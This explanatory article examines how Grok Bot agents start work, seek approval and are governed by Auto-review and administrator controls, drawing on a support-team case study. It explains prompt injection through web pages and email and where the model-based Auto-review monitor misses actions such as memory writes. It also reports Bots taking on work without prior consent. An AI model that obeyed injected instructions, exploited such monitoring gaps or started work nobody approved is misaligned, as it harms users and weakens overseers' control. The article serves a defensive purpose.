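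Slack promises that Slackbot, its built-in assistant, shows people only what they can already access and that conversations with it are private. Two colleagues who ask it about the same contract may get different answers if only one of them can open the file. A Team Bot that has the contract as a shared file can answer both.

The two products overlap in other ways. Salesforce's *Welcome to Slackforce. Build live, interactive interfaces in Slack* describes Slackbot as a personal agent that can also update Salesforce records, run scheduled tasks and connect to more than 20 partner apps. People can tag it into a channel to help the whole group. The permission check limits what Slackbot can look up, but everyone in the channel sees the reply, so the check can't by itself stop someone from asking for sensitive information where others shouldn't see it.

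Slackbot's rule is easier to explain and audit, because access stays with the person who has it. A Team Bot can follow nearly the same rule if its owner uses only plugins with individual sign-ins and adds no sensitive files or keys. Sharing access through the Bot makes it both more useful and riskier, because it lets people use access they don't have themselves.

### What happens when a team gets a shared agent

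Teams that share an agent have to settle more than its permissions. In a qualitative study, *Working with Agentic `Teammates'*, Qadri and colleagues (2026) examined a persistent, self-starting AI agent that several teams used at a large technology company. The agent disrupted unwritten rules about how colleagues worked together. People also had to work out what kind of relationship to have with it, how much to trust it and which decisions to keep for themselves.

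The study covers one company and was not designed to measure how often such problems occur or whether an agent leaks private information. Its findings are still relevant to Team Bots because reviewing what a Bot learns is partly a social matter. If Ruth rejects Omar's method, she overrules a colleague about how to do his job, and if she approves it, she changes how Karen does hers. Before November, a team might have decided this in a meeting. With a Team Bot, Ruth can decide alone, and Karen may not hear of the change until her figures come out differently.

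## Bots that offer to start work unasked

An AI agent that works "without being asked" may be following an instruction someone gave it weeks ago, or it may have no instruction. SpaceXSI used the phrase loosely when it released version 1.0. It wrote directly under the title that Bots "take on work without being asked", and a few lines later that they "recognize work that needs to be done and offer to take it on". The second description gives Bots less freedom, because a Bot that makes an offer still waits for an answer.

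### Four ways for work to begin

Without a new request from the user, a bot can start work on a schedule, after an event, after the user accepts an offer, or without any consent. These cases differ in when a person agrees and how much they know about the job at that point.

| How the work begins | When a person agrees | Example | Does Grok Bot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled routine | In advance, for every run | A list of at-risk customers each weekday at eight | Yes |
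| Routine set off by an event | In advance, for every matching event | Reproducing a bug when a Slack message asks for it | Yes |
| Offer that a person accepts | Just before the work begins | Preparing launch material as a deadline approaches | Yes, mainly through the primary Bot |
| Work with no prior consent | Afterwards or never | Drafting proposals before anyone has mentioned a renewal | SpaceXSI advertises it, but the evidence favors an offer first |

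With a scheduled routine, the user has already described the job and chosen the time. According to SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines*, a Bot can own up to 50 routines, scheduled runs must be at least five minutes apart, and all of a user's routines together can run up to 300 times an hour. A new routine first runs at its next scheduled time, so a daily 8:00 a.m. routine created at 8:05 a.m. first runs the next morning.

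Many routines begin as ordinary requests. In an example from SpaceXAI's September essay on the design of Grok Bot, a user asks one Bot to check on the others, likes the result and asks the Bot to repeat the check every morning. The Bot creates a routine called "Morning Briefing" and then delivers the briefing each day without further prompting, as the user requested.

An event-triggered routine settles less in advance, because the user agrees to a type of event without seeing the particular one. The event can be a Slack message, an email, an alert from a monitoring service such as PagerDuty, or a webhook (a call another program sends to a web address). In one of SpaceXSI's examples, the Bot watches a Slack channel for messages containing both a support ticket link and the phrase "needs repro". It then opens the ticket, reproduces the fault on a test system and reports in its own chat, but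 may not reply in Slack without approval.

The trigger's wording determines how much the user has agreed to. A routine that responds to every new message in a channel will also respond to jokes and lunch plans. SpaceXSI advises against such triggers, partly because a busy channel can use up a week's allowance in a day.

*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes IncidentWatch, a Bot that monitors the company's support queue for sudden clusters of similar tickets and alerts staff. The support team assigned it this ongoing job, so nobody has to ask for each alert. A separate Bot closes the affected tickets, but only in batches that a person has approved.

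Work that a user agreed to in advance can continue after the user has lost interest in it. If a user is away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep their routines running and pause them if there is no reply. SpaceXSI notes that Bots hidden from the sidebar stay active and their routines continue, so a user can overlook a Bot that is still working.

One person can also approve a routine for other people. Routines on a shared Bot usually belong to one member, but some have a menu offering "Only me" and "Everyone with access". According to SpaceXSI, choosing "Everyone with access" runs the routine for everyone who can use the Bot. A sales manager could set up a Monday report this way for ten people who never requested it.

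### Whether a Bot asks first

SpaceXSI's boldest claim, on the product page, is that Bots "notice what needs doing and get started before anyone asks". In the page's example, a Sales Bot messages a salesperson at 8:02 a.m. about four accounts that renew next month. It has already pulled their usage figures, run health checks and drafted proposals. Read literally, this means the Bot did the work without prior consent.

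In November, 钛媒体 described a more cautious process in which the primary Bot offers help and starts only after the user agrees. Sensitive actions within the job still need separate approval.

SpaceXSI's current documentation doesn't specify whether the primary Bot asks before starting a job. According to its page on that Bot, last updated on 12 November, the Bot "checks in with you on its own", which could mean before starting a job or after finishing one. The rule that it asks first therefore rests on 钛媒体's report and on the word "offer" in the 1.0 announcement.

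The new feature still probably works by having the Bot offer to start a task and wait for the user's consent. The announcement and the press account both describe it this way, and they cover the feature more closely than the product page does. The Sales Bot's message could also have come from a routine, if a salesperson had once asked for a morning check on renewals. It arrives at 8:02, and SpaceXSI's sample routines tend to run at eight. SpaceXSI doesn't say what prompted the Bot, so the example can't prove either reading.

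Even on the literal reading, the Sales Bot has only prepared things and hasn't sent a proposal to a customer. A salesperson who doesn't want the proposals can delete them in a few seconds. SpaceXSI likewise recommends that people who write routines let the Bot draft or recommend first, and require approval before it sends, purchases, deletes or publishes anything.

Unrequested preparation still uses some of the weekly allowance, and the Bot opens customer records that nobody asked it to open. Since a Bot works through its user's accounts, the customer database may record that the salesperson viewed all four customer accounts early in the morning. This would be harmless in most sales teams, but it could break a rule in a hospital or a bank, where staff may need a reason to open a file.

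Bots also do some smaller things unasked. According to SpaceXSI, an existing Bot can suggest a new Bot for a long-lived job or create one. Bots can also message each other to hand off work. Users have no switch to prevent this, so they have to tell the Bots to ask first. If a Bot "keeps starting new work", SpaceXSI recommends opening its chat and asking it to stop.

A user who wants every Bot to ask first can tell each one, "Ask before you start anything I haven't requested," and ask it to remember this as a lasting rule. The instruction does not block a Bot from acting, and SpaceXSI advises users to back safety boundaries with approvals and Auto-review rules instead of relying on memory alone. However, Auto-review checks risky actions, and reading a usage report may not count as one. The stricter remedy is to sign the Bot out of systems it has no regular reason to use.

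### The primary Bot

SpaceXSI calls the primary Bot the user's main point of contact. A user without one sees a prompt to create one or promote an existing Bot. The user can replace the primary Bot later from the sidebar menu on a computer or the Bot's own menu on a phone.

The choice of Bot affects how good the offers are, because Bots' memories are mostly separate. A Bot that has spent two months on someone's projects has more to work from than a new one. If the user gives the role to a different Bot, that Bot presumably won't have everything the previous one had stored.

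A user moving from another AI assistant can transfer the information it has about them to the primary Bot. Grok Bot supplies a question to paste into the old assistant, which replies with that information. The user pastes the reply into Grok Bot's settings, and Grok Bot sends it to the primary Bot. Any mistakes in the reply will carry over, so it makes sense to read it before importing it.

According to 钛媒体, Bots find possible work by combining the user's goals and priorities with information about a project's progress, deadlines and past discussions. For example, a Bot responsible for a product launch might prepare the material and follow up on unfinished tasks as the deadline approaches. It would also remind people of decisions they need to make.

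Suppose Elena is launching a coffee machine, and she told her primary Bot last week that the press kit was due on Friday. On Wednesday the Bot finds product photos in the project folder but no text, so it asks whether she would like a draft. If Elena agrees, it can pass the specifications to her writing Bot and ask her research Bot to check the claims about energy use. If she declines, she has lost a few seconds and has no unwanted draft in her folder.

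How useful the offer is depends on the information the Bot has. If Elena moved the deadline during a phone call and never wrote it down, the Bot will prompt her about the old date. It may also miss that a colleague has the text on a laptop. She can correct the Bot, but it can't detect conversations it had no access to.

The primary Bot coordinates the work by sending messages to other Bots. Each one wakes up, handles its request and can reply later. SpaceXSI notes that the user can see these handoffs in the conversation. It recommends giving each stage a single owner, because several handoffs at once can lead Bots to duplicate work. Every message between Bots also counts toward the user's allowance, so accepting one offer may use Elena's allowance on three Bots.

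A Team Bot can't be anyone's primary Bot. SpaceXSI doesn't say why, but the design suggests it's because a primary Bot has to know one person's priorities, while a Team Bot serves many people whose priorities may conflict.

Starting work unasked also poses a practical problem for a Team Bot, because in a Slack channel it acts for whoever mentioned it. If it started a job without being mentioned, it would be unclear whose Bots and accounts it could use and whose allowance the job should count against. A primary Bot does not have this problem because it has only one user.

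### Speaking up in a Slack thread

钛媒体 reports that a Team Bot can follow a discussion among several people, identify who is responsible for what, and offer information or help unasked at a suitable moment.

SpaceXSI's 1.0 announcement gives the example of a hypothetical product launch, which 钛媒体 retells. While a team is discussing how to promote the product, the Bot finds that recent customer research conflicts with the message the team favors, and it raises this in the discussion. Once the team has settled on a direction, the Bot can coordinate other Bots to revise the marketing material.

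A bot needs less permission to point out the conflict than to revise the material, because a warning changes nothing in the company's files and people can ignore it. If the research is sound, one unrequested message could save the team from printing brochures about the wrong feature. Employees would expect a human colleague with the same information to speak up.

The revision is harder to classify. In the example, it follows the team's decision about what the campaign should emphasize, but the team may not have decided who should rewrite it. Suppose a manager replies, "Fine, let's lead with battery life." The Bot could take this as permission to have three documents changed, when the manager may have meant only to end the argument. A copywriter may already be working on one of those documents.

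The Bot would remove the doubt by asking, "Shall I update the brochure, the web page and the email?" This would also show everyone in the thread what was about to change. SpaceXSI promises that Bots offer to take work on, which implies a question like this, but the retold example doesn't include one. A team can ask for one in the Bot's instructions. The question matters more in shared conversations, where formal approvals are weaker than in a private chat.

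Some offers concern the Bot's own future behavior. In an example on SpaceXSI's product page, a user mentions that the customer Acme only signs annual contracts. The Bot saves the fact and offers to make annual renewal the default for Acme, with the buttons "Update" and "Not now". 钛媒体 describes a similar screenshot in which a campaign Bot has drawn two lessons from a team's edits to its headphone advertising: to open with the benefit to the customer instead of a list of specifications, and then to support that benefit with facts. The Bot suggests doing the same in later campaigns.

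Suggestions like these take little time to consider and save people from repeating themselves, but they can turn a single case into a general rule. Acme's preference applies only to Acme, and the lesson about headphones might not suit industrial pumps, whose buyers may want the specifications first. Whoever accepts a suggestion should check how widely it will apply.

### Email that nobody requested

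An email to a customer is harder to undo than a draft in a folder, so SpaceXSI has different rules for messages the user requested and messages a Bot writes unasked. The rules also depend on whether the message comes from the user's account or the Bot's address.

When a Bot prepares a message from the user's Gmail, Outlook or Slack account, it shows a draft by default so the user can check the recipients, text and attachments before sending it. If an attachment has changed since the Bot prepared the draft, Grok Bot reopens the draft instead of sending it, according to SpaceXSI. This prevents the user from approving one version of a price list and sending another.

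The user can turn drafts off for a single Bot. The Bot then sends messages directly, subject to the user's Auto-review settings. Only the Bot's owner sees this option, and it isn't available in group chats.

When a Bot writes from its own mail.grokbot.com address, by contrast, it keeps as drafts only the messages that the user didn't request in chat. If Elena tells her Bot, "Ask the caterer to move lunch to one o'clock," the Bot can send that email once Auto-review has passed it. But if a routine she set up detects a late delivery and writes to the supplier, the email waits until she presses Send, because she hasn't seen it or confirmed that the delivery is really late. The distinction is sensible, because a person who has just asked for an email knows roughly what it will contain.

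SpaceXSI states the stricter rule for the Bot's own address, not for the user's Gmail or Outlook account. Someone who turns off drafts to send requested messages faster may therefore also remove the pause before a routine sends messages in their name. It is safer to leave drafts on for any Bot that runs routines, and to turn them off only for a Bot that sends what its owner has just requested.

SpaceXSI adds an unsubscribe link to newsletters and first-contact emails sent from a Bot's address, so recipients can opt out if a user approves too many. If an administrator turns off the email feature, email routines stop but existing addresses still receive mail. A customer could therefore keep writing to an address that no Bot can read.

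### Why SpaceXSI wanted Bots to start work

SpaceXAI's design essay of 3 September gives the fullest account of why Bots offer to start work unasked. The designers wanted a Bot to outlast any one chat, but a lasting Bot would still sit idle if it had to wait for a prompt.

Routines were the team's first way to let a Bot start work unasked. The team initially treated them as a secondary setting, then moved them to a Bot's main screen as they became more important to work that runs by itself. The conversation shows which routines have run, so the user can review results or deal with an exception. The designers expected more work to eventually begin with no user present.

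According to the essay, as people created more Bots, some made a "Chief of Staff" Bot to direct the others, so that they could give instructions in one place. The designers considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit controls for handing over work, but concluded that each would give the user more to manage. They left routine coordination to Bots and decisions that need judgment to people. The primary Bot looks like a built-in version of the "Chief of Staff" Bots that users had made.

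The team also wanted people to supervise Bots less. It tried showing a Bot's computer in a floating window, beside the conversation, in a pop-up panel and on the full screen. Making the computer more prominent encouraged people to watch it more. In the final design, an icon shows that the computer is active, and the user can open a side panel or take control when necessary.

Users didn't entirely share that wish. When the designers displayed a short description of a Bot's current step, people wanted to see the other steps as well. The team found in its research that users mainly wanted reassurance that the Bot was still working and on the right track. The designers settled on an animated avatar that shows the current action when the user points at it. The movement shows that a Bot is busy, but not whether it has understood the job.

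The case for less supervision is strongest when errors are easy to spot and fix. Nobody needs to watch a Bot sort receipts if the total has to match a bank statement. The case is weaker for a market analysis, where a wrong assumption in the first five minutes can lead to a plausible report that takes an hour to check. The essay has no figures on whether people completed more work or caught fewer mistakes with the less visible design.

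Offers arrived about a month after the essay, and they are more cautious than the future it describes because a person has to accept an offer before the Bot starts work. This delays the Bot when its user is asleep, but it also lets the user correct a misunderstanding before work begins. That may be the best opportunity to catch one if the user won't be watching the Bot's screen.

### When an offer saves time

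Every offer takes some of the reader's attention, even if they decline it. Suppose a useful offer saves Elena 20 minutes, after subtracting the time she spends checking the result, and each offer takes her one minute to read and judge. Offers then save her time overall if more than one in 20 is useful. If each offer interrupts concentrated work and she loses five minutes, more than one in four has to be useful. An offer that could save her only four minutes would never be worth that interruption.

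This suggests that a primary Bot should offer substantial jobs at natural breaks, such as the start of the day, and save small suggestions for later. To measure the benefit, Elena can count how many offers she accepts over two weeks and how many of the results she uses. If few are useful, she can tell the Bot which kinds of offers to stop making.

In a shared channel of 40 people, an unrequested message that takes 30 seconds to read can use up to 20 minutes of their combined time, even if only one of them needed it. It can also cause friction. A Bot that publicly offers to finish someone's overdue task could easily upset a team's unwritten rules, as the agent in the study by Qadri and colleagues did.

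A Bot that finishes a draft before asking saves the user a decision and a wait, which helps if it usually drafts what the user wants. But if Elena wants only one draft in four, each draft she uses takes four drafts' worth of her allowance, and she has to look at all four. If the Bot offers first, she uses her allowance only on the draft she wants and on the Bot's search for work to suggest.

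## Approvals and administrator controls

Accepting a Bot's offer starts a job but doesn't approve every step in it, and some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. For these steps, Grok Bot relies on Auto-review, the separate model that checks a Bot's actions, and on a person who decides when Auto-review requires it. Companies can also limit what Bots can access and keep records of what they do, but most of these controls come only with the Enterprise plan.

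### One email, from request to sending

Suppose Nadia, an account manager, tells her Bot to email Hartley Foods its renewal quote. By default, she would get a draft to edit and send herself. But she has turned drafts off for this Bot, so it would send the email directly from her Gmail account. Auto-review evaluates that step before it happens.

Auto-review takes into account what Nadia asked for. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, only her own messages count as her request, not text from an email or a web page. Her instruction therefore supports sending the quote to Hartley Foods, but it wouldn't support copying in a second company on the basis of a suggestion in an old email.

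Auto-review can allow the email, deny it, or require Nadia's approval. Most actions run without needing approval, so Nadia would usually just hear that the Bot had sent the quote. If Auto-review requires her approval, a card appears in the chat with the proposed action and its details. Some cards include a warning, for example that the action can't be undone or shares data outside the chat.

The card usually has three buttons. "Allow once" sends this email without saving a rule. "Always allow" sends it and saves a rule that lets the Bot take similar actions without asking. "Deny" stops the email, and the Bot won't try again or ask about it until Nadia sends another message. Any message seems to lift that block, so if she never wants the quote sent, she should also tell the Bot not to send it.

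"Always allow" calls for caution because Nadia is looking at one customer's quote, but the saved rule may cover quotes she hasn't seen. SpaceXSI advises members to prefer "Allow once" for anything that involves accounts, money or shared resources.

A card in a conversation that Nadia started stays open until she answers it, sends a new message instead, or changes her Auto-review settings. A card from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action. If a routine needs approval at 3 a.m., the card will expire before Nadia wakes up, and she'll have to ask the Bot to try again. An overnight job therefore works better if it ends with a draft or recommendation that she can deal with in the morning.

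Approving or denying a step doesn't affect earlier ones. If the Bot has already changed the renewal price in Salesforce, denying the email leaves the new price in place. Nadia could have prevented this by writing, "Prepare the quote, but don't change any records, and show me the email before you send it." SpaceXSI calls a limit in the request the strongest boundary. That overstates its strength, since it works only if the Bot follows the instruction, but a clear limit also gives Auto-review something definite to compare the Bot's actions with.

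For a customer email, the default draft is a better check than a card because Nadia can correct a clumsy sentence in the draft, while a card only lets her accept or refuse the message.

### What Auto-review does not check

In its security documentation, SpaceXSI says Auto-review covers command-line instructions, calls to connected apps, use of the cloud computer's screen, changes to routines, and handoffs of work to other agents. The company adds that Auto-review misses some side effects, including memory writes and most settings changes. Elsewhere, SpaceXSI describes Auto-review more broadly, as checking every action a Bot is about to take.

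Auto-review doesn't check what a personal Bot saves to memory, which matters because the Bot decides by itself what to remember. Suppose Nadia's Bot wrongly concludes from one unusual deal that Hartley Foods always gets a 15% discount, and saves that as a fact. A month later, the Bot writes a quote that includes the discount. Auto-review finds that Nadia asked for a quote and that it is going to the right customer. It may let the quote through because it has no independent way to verify the price.

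Auto-review can also misjudge the actions it does check. SpaceXSI cautions that auto-review, because it is model-based, should "complement, not replace" explicit approval boundaries and least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires.

The documentation gives no error rate, but even a low one would let mistakes through regularly. Suppose a company's Bots propose 50 actions a day that need a person's decision, and Auto-review wrongly approves one in 500. One mistake would then get through every ten working days on average. The harm would depend on what the Bot can access. For example, a Bot with read-only access to the customer database can't delete a record, even if Auto-review approves the deletion.

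Auto-review is on by default, but a member can switch it off unless an administrator has enforced it. While it is off, the Bot runs actions without checking them first, and Grok Bot keeps the member's rules but doesn't use them.

### Ask first and allow automatically

Grok Bot has no fixed list of actions that need approval. SpaceXSI says whether an action needs approval depends on the tool, the risk and the user's rules. Rules make this more predictable. To set a rule, a member describes an action in ordinary words and chooses "Ask first" or "Allow automatically".

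An ask-first rule always stops a matching action. An allow rule lets a matching action go ahead unless Auto-review finds another reason to stop it. If both match, the ask-first rule applies. Suppose Nadia allows her Bot to reply to emails but tells it to ask before sending any email outside the company. The Bot can reply to a colleague without her approval, but it needs her approval to reply to Hartley Foods.

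Each member can have 20 rules of each type. If a member already has 20 allow rules, pressing "Always allow" on a card replaces the oldest one. The Bot will then probably ask about something it used to do without asking, which is a nuisance but safer than acting without approval.

SpaceXSI recommends narrow rules and warns against ones like "allow everything in the browser", because websites change. Such a rule, written to let the bot look up train times, would also cover the company's bank website. SpaceXSI suggests that the bot always ask before deploying to production (changing software that customers are using), sending external email, making payments or accepting legal terms.

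Enterprise administrators can write rules for everyone on the team. Members can see these rules but can't edit them, and a member's own rules can only make the result stricter. The team's rules apply only while the administrator enforces Auto-review.

Teams and Enterprise customers can also set "Team Rules", which are instructions that every member's Bots follow, such as never moving company data to personal accounts. These rules guide a Bot's behavior but don't produce an approval card.

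### Passwords and payment cards

When a Bot reaches a login page, it first looks for a login in Vault, Grok Bot's store for saved credentials. If there isn't one, it tries a connected password manager such as 1Password, and then shows the user a secure form. The model can see which logins the user has saved, but not the passwords.

With 1Password, the user approves each login the first time a Bot asks for it. SpaceXSI notes that the login then stays available in later chats. A Bot with access to the inbox can also read one-time codes that websites send by email, so connecting Gmail may let it get past a second login check that the user expected to handle in person.

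Hiding a password from the model prevents it from repeating the password in a message or file, but doesn't limit what the Bot can do after signing in. A Bot signed in to the company's bank portal can do anything the account allows.

Saved payment cards are an exception to the secrecy. When a user chats with a Bot in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can read a Vault card's number and security code, which it needs to fill in a checkout form. Grok Bot also doesn't ask for separate approval each time it fills in a saved card. SpaceXSI describes both behaviors in documentation updated on 23 November, but its security FAQ from 12 November still says the model doesn't see saved cards. The 23 November documentation is more reliable because it is newer and more specific.

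A user who wants to approve every payment should leave the save option unticked when entering a card in a secure form. Another choice is Link, a payment wallet that lists Grok Bot among the agents it works with and creates a virtual card number for each purchase. The user can approve each amount or set a budget, which gives the Bot some freedom but limits the loss from a mistake.

Vault isn't available on Team Bots, so a member's saved card doesn't become a shared one.

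### The main controls and their defaults

A Bot can reach only the accounts its user signs it in to. SpaceXSI cited this limit on 3 September, when it opened Grok Bot to large companies and described it as "secure by default". The description is fair for account access, but the default administrator settings in SpaceXSI's guide are much more open.

| Control | What it does | Default | Plans that can change it |
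|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced Auto-review | Prevents members from turning Auto-review off | Off | Enterprise |
| Network limits | Restrict which sites the cloud computers can reach | All sites allowed | Enterprise |
| Action recording | Logs what Bots did | Off | Enterprise |
| Administrator rights on the cloud computer | Let Bots run commands with full control of the machine | On | Enterprise |
| Work on a member's own machine | Caps what Bots may do there | Each member decides; the member's own setting asks every time | Teams and Enterprise |
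| Data retention | Deletes unused Bots, idle computers or old messages after a chosen period | Off | Enterprise |
| Inference hooks | Let the company's own security server screen requests to the model | Inactive until set up | Enterprise (beta) |

Only Enterprise administrators can change six of these seven settings, and five of those six have no effect until an administrator acts. Companies on the Teams plan don't see the six.

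Network limits have the most exceptions. An administrator can block up to 50 named sites or permit only an approved list. SpaceXSI says that blocking named sites is a best effort and not a security boundary. An approved list is stricter, but it covers only the cloud computers. Bots reach most connected apps from Cursor's servers, so the list doesn't apply to those apps until the administrator turns on a separate switch. If a company blocks the connector for a file-sharing service, a Bot can still open that service's website in the browser, so the company has to block both the connector and the website to keep Bots off the service.

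After a mistake, action recording helps a company work out what happened, as long as it was already turned on. If Hartley Foods complains about an email, the record can show that a Bot used the Gmail connector and whether Auto-review or a person allowed it. The record doesn't include the email's text, so Nadia would have to find that in her sent mail. Cursor keeps these records for 90 days. To receive them, a company also has to set up an export to its own logging system.

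Administrator rights on the cloud computer are less risky for most customers than they sound, because the machine is separate from other users' machines and all of one person's Bots already share its files and logins. A company that installs its own monitoring software there has a better reason to turn these rights off, because a program with them can usually change other software on the computer.

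Auto-review governs only the cloud computer, so work on a member's own machine needs a separate decision. The first time a Bot asks to run a command on someone's laptop, that person can choose "Always allow", which covers commands from all of their Bots. Choosing "Always allow" for an email saves a much narrower rule. SpaceXSI recommends that administrators set the team's limit to "Never allow" unless Bots have a specific need to work on members' machines.

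An administrator can set data retention to delete any Bot that nobody has messaged for a period of 60 to 365 days, along with its memories and routines. This could delete a Bot that is still useful, such as one that prepares a monthly report without needing any messages. The owner gets an email 30 days before the deletion and can keep the Bot by messaging it. Data retention also deletes old messages, but without notice, and nobody can recover the deleted data.

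Enterprise companies can set different rules for different groups. Except for network limits, these rules can only loosen the team's settings. One option lets a group's members turn off Auto-review even when the company enforces it for everyone else. Someone in several groups gets the most permissive of their rules, so an administrator checking enforcement has to look at the group rules as well as the main switch.

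### Shared chats where nobody can approve

According to SpaceXSI, a Team Bot runs without Auto-review in chats where nobody can answer an approval request, unless an Enterprise administrator enforces Auto-review. This is probably because a Bot that asked for approval there would get stuck, but it also lets through the actions that most need checking.

The gap may have narrowed. SpaceXSI's messaging page, last updated on 12 November, says that approval requests don't appear in group chats, but by 23 November SpaceXSI was describing approval cards in both Slack threads and group chats. The later date suggests that SpaceXSI changed the product between the two updates. Only the person whose request the Bot is handling can answer a card, and the group chat cards have no "Always allow" button.

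SpaceXSI hasn't published a list of the chats where nobody can answer. One may be a Slack thread where the person asking has no linked Grok Bot account. Until SpaceXSI clarifies this, it is safer for administrators to assume that some shared chats still lack the check.

Approvals matter more for a shared Bot because the people giving it work may not know what it can do. Suppose the owner of a sales Bot has given it a key that lets it edit the customer database. Someone in a Slack channel asks it to tidy up the duplicate entries for Hartley Foods, and it merges two records that belonged to separate subsidiaries. The owner would have seen the danger but isn't in the channel, and the person who asked may not have known that the Bot could edit records. An approval card would have shown that person the merge before it happened.

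With a personal Bot, the same person usually grants access, makes the request and sees the result. With a Team Bot, different people often do these things. A shared login adds to the problem because the Bot's changes appear under a Manager's name.

Enforcing Auto-review makes Team Bots check risky actions in these chats too. If a check requires an approval that nobody there can give, the Bot presumably doesn't act, so the team may have to repeat the request in a private chat. That inconvenience is worth accepting when a Bot can change customer records. Teams customers can't enforce Auto-review, so it is safer for them to give Bots in shared channels read-only keys.

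### Hostile instructions in what a Bot reads

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text, so it may follow instructions in a web page or an email as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a risk for any agent that reads material from strangers, and a more serious one if the agent can also send messages or change records.

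SpaceXSI describes several defenses. Grok Bot marks outside content as untrusted when it passes it to the model, and Auto-review compares the Bot's actions with what the member asked for. If the customer has a security server, that server can screen the content before it reaches the model. SpaceXSI also says that instructions in email sent to a Bot's own address never count as the user's permission to send or do anything.

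These defenses depend partly on models judging text correctly, and prompt injection exploits their failures to do so. SpaceXSI therefore cites three other controls that it says don't rely on a model's judgment: network limits, approvals for individual actions, and the separation between users.

Each of these protections has gaps. Network limits allow every site by default, and only Enterprise customers can change that. Approvals give a person the final decision, but in many cases a model, Auto-review, decides whether to show the approval card. The separation between users protects Nadia's colleagues if her Bot reads a hostile page, but it doesn't protect her own files and accounts, which all her Bots share.

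SpaceXSI acknowledges that its controls reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The most dependable protection for a small company is to divide the work so that a Bot that reads the open web has access to little it could misuse. This requires a separate Cursor user with few logins, because a second Bot on the same account would share the first Bot's logins.

Drafts also help, which is another reason to leave them on for a Bot that handles outside material. If instructions on a hostile page led Nadia's Bot to write to a stranger, she would see the unfamiliar recipient in the draft before anything left the company.

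### The settings SpaceXSI recommends

SpaceXSI recommends that companies with sensitive data change many of Grok Bot's defaults. It advises administrators to restrict network access, enforce Auto-review and add team rules. Before turning Grok Bot on, they should also review which connectors they permit, because every permitted connector is available to all of a member's Bots. SpaceXSI also recommends turning off Bots' ability to hand coding work to Cursor's separate coding agents if they don't need it.

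An administrator can restrict the network to a list of approved addresses. If they extend this restriction to connected apps before adding the addresses that the company's connectors use, Bots will lose access to those apps. New inference hooks start in a trial mode that blocks nothing but records what they would have refused, so a company can check whether its rules would stop ordinary work.

To end a departing employee's access, an administrator has to shut down the person's cloud computer, remove them from the team or turn off Grok Bot for their group, and end their sessions in the company's sign-on system. Shutting down the computer alone stops the current work, but the next session starts a fresh machine with the same files.

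Members can help mostly by limiting Bots' access and, as SpaceXSI advises, starting a new Bot on read-only tasks and drafts. Teams on the Teams plan must rely on these habits for much of the protection that an Enterprise administrator could enforce with a setting. A Teams administrator can block connectors, restrict who shares Bots and forbid work on members' own machines, but can't stop members from turning off Auto-review.

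## Customer support at SpaceXSI and Cursor

SpaceXSI's support team received 175% more tickets after it began using Grok Bot and hired no one to handle them, according to the company's *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support*, published on 22 September 2026. The team serves customers of both SpaceXSI and Cursor, which SpaceX had owned since 14 August, so this is the vendor's account of its own product.

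SpaceXSI also sells AI for customer support, and its sales page *AI-powered customer support* advertises a 60% cut in first-response time and three times as many tickets handled per agent. The support team has an advantage over most buyers because it works for the company that builds the Bot and can ask the developers to fix problems it runs into.

### Support before Grok Bot

*How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor* describes how support staff already relied on the company's own AI coding tool to investigate customers' problems. In many cases, they had to determine whether the customer had found a bug or the software was working as intended. The support engineer would add the relevant runbook, a written procedure for a known type of problem, to the conversation with the tool and compare it with the customer's symptoms.

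If the problem was a bug, the tool turned the evidence into a formatted report in Linear, which Cursor's engineers use to track bugs. When several customers asked the same question, staff could ask Cursor in Slack to update the documentation. A person ran each of these investigations, and the AI did the searching and writing.

Other tickets may never have reached a person. In December 2025, Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk*, reported that AI handled about 80% of support tickets, according to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. The headline describes these as employees' tickets, although Truell seems to have been talking about customers'. If so, Grok Bot replaced or extended an operation that AI already largely ran, and the "before" in SpaceXSI's comparison already included a lot of AI support.

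### How Grok Bot started on tickets

The merger combined two support teams and gave them more products to cover, including Grok Bot, which had launched days earlier. SpaceXSI's list of posts also shows the releases of a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August and the coding agent Grok Build on the web and phones a week later. Each launch was likely to bring questions. SpaceX has since given Cursor itself the Grok Build name, as Smith (2026) reported on 2 December in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

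Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, uses a voice model called Grok Voice for its phone line, so its calls are not evidence about Grok Bot. Grok Voice resolves more than 15,000 Starlink support and sales calls a day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026).

The support team introduced Grok Bot in stages. The team connected it to Plain, where they manage tickets, and to Linear. The Bot then worked on tickets as if it were responsible for them, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve any action that would make a change. Before any customer saw the result, staff could check whether the Bot had understood the problem and proposed a sensible next step.

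As the Bot became more reliable, the team began recording the steps it took in every run (a trace) and grading the result (an evaluation). Staff could then find the step where the Bot had gone wrong and adjust its setup. SpaceXSI also widened the Bot's role from handling single tickets to helping the team understand and improve the whole operation.

A customer might write that Cursor logs her out whenever she switches from her desktop to her laptop. In the first stage, the Bot would read the ticket in Plain, look in Linear for reports of the same fault, and leave a note for the support engineer. In the note, it might identify the problem as a known bug and suggest telling her so. The engineer would decide whether that was right and approve any reply. If the Bot had blamed her internet connection, a trace could show whether it had missed the bug report or found it and misread it.

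Support Bot now handles communication with customers, as Bowie and Hopkinson wrote in October, so it would write to her itself. It probably sends at least some replies without anyone reading them first. If people still approved every reply, the same staff would have 2.75 times as many to check, which would use up much of the time the Bot saved.

Some billing questions may go to a different Bot. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes a Billing Support Bot that reports to SpaceXSI's billing lead. It is one of several Bots the company uses outside customer support.

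### When many customers report the same fault

Support Bot works with two other bots during outages and other incidents. IncidentWatch alerts staff to clusters of similar tickets, which is useful because customers sometimes report a fault before the company's engineering alarms go off. IncidentSweep closes the affected tickets in a batch once there is an answer.

On 18 September, IncidentSweep cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes. Bowie and Hopkinson say the team would previously have spent hours replying one by one or used a bulk macro, which sends a standard message to many tickets at once but gives much less control over who receives it.

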